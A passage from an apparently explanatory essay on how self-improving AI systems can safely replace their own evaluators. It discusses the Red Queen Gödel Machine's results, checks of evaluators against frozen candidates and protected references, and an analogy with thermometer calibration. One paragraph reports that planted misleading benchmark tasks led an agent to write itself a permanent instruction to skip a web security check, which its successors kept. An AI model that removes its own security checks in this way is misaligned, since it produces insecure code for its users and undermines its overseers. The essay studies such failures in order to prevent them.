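4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It re-scores earlier agents only when the search returns to them.

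Deleting the old scores matters because a 70% from a lenient reviewer may mean less than a 60% from a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. Re-scoring takes a manageable amount of compute if replacements become less frequent. If each epoch ends after twice as many evaluations as the previous one, the total re-scoring is at most twice the original evaluation budget.

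Choosing evaluators by their anchor scores also limits how much worse they can get. If every estimate is within 2 points of the evaluator's true anchor score, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. But the search keeps reusing the same examples, so the estimates may become too optimistic, as scores on reused tests usually do.

#### Results

The table compares the best agents from this system with those from a similar search whose evaluators never changed.

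| Task | Anchor for the evaluator | Result with a fixed evaluator | Result with evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE benchmark) | Accepted and rejected code changes | 75.0% solved | 82.1% solved |
| Programming (Polyglot benchmark) | Accepted and rejected pull requests | 69.9% solved | 71.7% solved |
| Writing scientific papers | Accept or reject decisions on papers | 21.8% accepted by AI reviewers | 40.5% accepted by AI reviewers |
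| Writing olympiad proofs | Human grades for proofs | 3.73 out of 7 from AI graders | 4.33 out of 7 from AI graders |

The programming results are the best evidence, because the final scores come from tasks that the search never used. The gains may still be partly luck. Both DeepSWE percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 28, so if the final test had only 28 tasks, the scores differ by just two.

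The paper-writing result is harder to interpret. No human reviewers read the papers. The four reviewers on the panel had different instructions and code, but all ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, so they could share its mistakes about what makes a good paper. The strictest reviewer accepted 1% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 5% of those from the best evolved writer.

For proofs, each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the difference of 0.6 could easily be chance. Without the system's own grader on the panel, its best prover scored 4.03, compared with 4.08 for a human-designed prover. These results don't show that evolving the grader produced a better prover, though the grader agreed more closely with human grades than the alternatives did.

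#### How independent the anchor is

Human labels meet Zenil and colleagues' condition in an important respect, because they existed before the search began and the system can't change them. By Koch's definitions, the system revises its evaluators, while the standard for choosing between them stays outside the system.

But the labels cover only part of the evaluator's job. The paper reviewer's anchor consists of decisions on human-written papers, but during the search the reviewer judges AI-written ones. A reviewer can agree well with the human decisions and still be too generous to AI-written papers. Iacob and colleagues found signs of this in the fixed-evaluator search, whose reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

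To correct this, they collected the AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI papers and 32% of the papers in the human dataset. People had accepted half of the papers in that dataset, and the reviewer agreed with them 80% of the time. These figures imply that, for every 100 papers in the dataset, the reviewer accepted about 31 of the 50 that people had accepted and about 1 of the 50 that people had rejected. It reached similar acceptance rates for both kinds of paper by becoming much stricter than people.

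It is unknown whether this made the reviewer more accurate about AI papers. The reward treated every paper in the collection as deserving rejection, but nobody had checked whether they did. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the AI papers are about as good as the human ones. Human judgments of even a small random sample of the AI papers would have provided an independent test.

### Scoring frozen candidates

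Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, suggest a way to examine any change of evaluator. The gate's owner freezes a set of candidates, scores each one with both the old and new evaluators, and compares the verdicts with a reference that the improvement process can't influence. Because the candidates don't change, any difference between the two sets of verdicts must come from the evaluators, apart from chance variation between runs.

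In this invented example, six frozen Breakout programs take the current test and two possible replacements. The reference for all three tests is a long series of real games that somebody else set up.

| Program | Old test | Replacement 1 | Replacement 2 | Protected reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | Accept | Accept | Good |
| B | Accept | Reject | Accept | Bad |
| C | Accept | Reject | Accept | Bad |
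| D | Reject | Accept | Accept | Good |
| E | Reject | Accept | Accept | Bad |
| F | Reject | Reject | Accept | Bad |
| Correct verdicts | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | |

Replacement 2 passes twice as many programs as the old test, so a system that adopted it would appear to have improved, even though no program had changed. But the reference shows that Replacement 2 is the worst of the three tests. Replacement 1 passes the same number of programs as the old test, so the pass rate gives no sign that it is better.

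Comparing the old and new verdicts shows only that something changed. Replacement 1 reverses the old verdict on four programs, and without the reference nobody could tell whether those reversals were corrections or new mistakes. Pu and colleagues similarly note that retesting the same versions makes scores comparable, but showing that the new evaluator is valid requires a reference from outside the loop.

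Six programs are far too few for a real decision. Replacement 1 was right on three of the four reversals, and if the two tests were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance 31% of the time. With 30 correct reversals out of 40, the probability would be about 0.1%. The owner should also look at which mistakes remain. Replacement 1 accepts program E, and if E had a dangerous fault, that one error could matter more than the three corrections.

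If none of the frozen programs has a certain fault, the check can't show whether the new test would catch it, so the set should include programs deliberately broken in different ways. The check also can't show how the proposer will respond to the new test, because the frozen programs date from when the proposer was trying to pass the old one.

A longer trial would help with that. To test changes to an improvement procedure as a whole, Pu and colleagues recommend starting two copies of the system from the same version with equal budgets, giving one the old procedure and the other the new, and later comparing what they produce. Such trials are rare. In a review of 114 studies that Pu and colleagues cite, 26 studies on recursive self-improvement claimed to improve an improvement procedure, but only four of them compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with matched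 budgets.

The protected reference relies on long games and human judgments, which take a lot of compute and human time. If it judged every candidate, it would also gradually leak information to the proposer. Using it only when the test changes, rather than as the gate, limits both the resources used and the leakage.

Replacing a bad test doesn't undo the changes it approved. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which misleading tasks planted in a benchmark led an agent to write itself a permanent instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept producing insecure code, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The Red Queen Gödel Machine deletes old scores when an evaluator changes, but it keeps the agents those scores helped produce. If a test turns out to have a serious fault, the system's owner may therefore need to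 re-examine every version that test approved.

### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

Sometimes no protected reference exists. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes an analogous problem in the history of thermometers. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault wanted to know which kind of thermometer to trust. A mercury thermometer gives true temperatures only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, he would have needed to know the true temperatures, which required a thermometer he already trusted.

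Regnault set a weaker requirement. Thermometers of a reliable kind should agree with one another even when people build them differently. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. They agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where he had set their scales, but gave different readings at high temperatures because each kind of glass expands differently. They couldn't all be right, and nothing in the readings showed which one was.

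Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled them with air at different densities, and their readings still agreed closely, so he preferred them for precise work. But this agreement didn't prove the readings were right, because if air expanded unevenly in the same way at every density, all the air thermometers would have had the same error.

The same reasoning applies to evaluators. If two of them disagree about a frozen candidate, the owner learns that at least one is wrong without needing a trusted reference. If they agree, the comparison has only failed to find a fault, and Lu warns that repeated agreement doesn't validate a learned judge. Agreement is more informative when the evaluators are built differently, just as comparing thermometers made of different kinds of glass exposed a problem that comparing a hundred identical ones would have missed.

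Agreement among AI evaluators is much weaker evidence than agreement among thermometers, because training can reward evaluators for agreeing with each other.

### Where the chain ends

One objection is that the protected reference also needs checking, and so does whatever checks it. This chain of checks must go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at an unproved assumption. If it has to stop at an assumption anyway, it isn't obvious why the system's own judgment is a worse place to stop than anyone else's.

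No chain of tests proves itself, but that doesn't make all unproved references equally good. A reference can expose a mistake in a test without being perfect. Its errors mainly need to differ from those of the test it is used to check.

Suppose test X gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 candidates and test Y on 60, and the reference used to compare them is wrong on 10. If the reference's errors are unrelated to those of either test, it will agree with X on about 74 candidates and with Y on about 58, so X still scores clearly higher. Now suppose Y makes all 10 of the reference's mistakes and X makes none of them. The reference then agrees with each test on exactly 70 candidates, even though it is as accurate as before, because only the overlap in errors has changed. A system's own judgment is therefore a poor final reference, since it is likely to share the errors of the tests the system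 wrote.

Zenil and colleagues call for a "chain of correction", in which each standard can fail in ways that some independent test could reveal. The later history of thermometers is an example. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature through the theory of heat instead of the expansion of any particular substance. Physicists then used measurements from ordinary thermometers to work out how far air thermometers departed from this definition, so imperfect instruments helped correct the scale they were based on.

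Nobody can prove that two sources of evidence are independent, and a mistake common to every step will survive any number of revisions. Small errors can also accumulate if each new reference only has to resemble the previous one. Milawa's series of proof checkers avoids this with a proof at every step, but only because no step adds new assumptions. For tests that rest on measurement or human judgment, occasional comparison with much older references can reveal a gradual shift. This requires the owner to keep the old tests, the frozen candidates and the reasons for each change where the system can't edit them.
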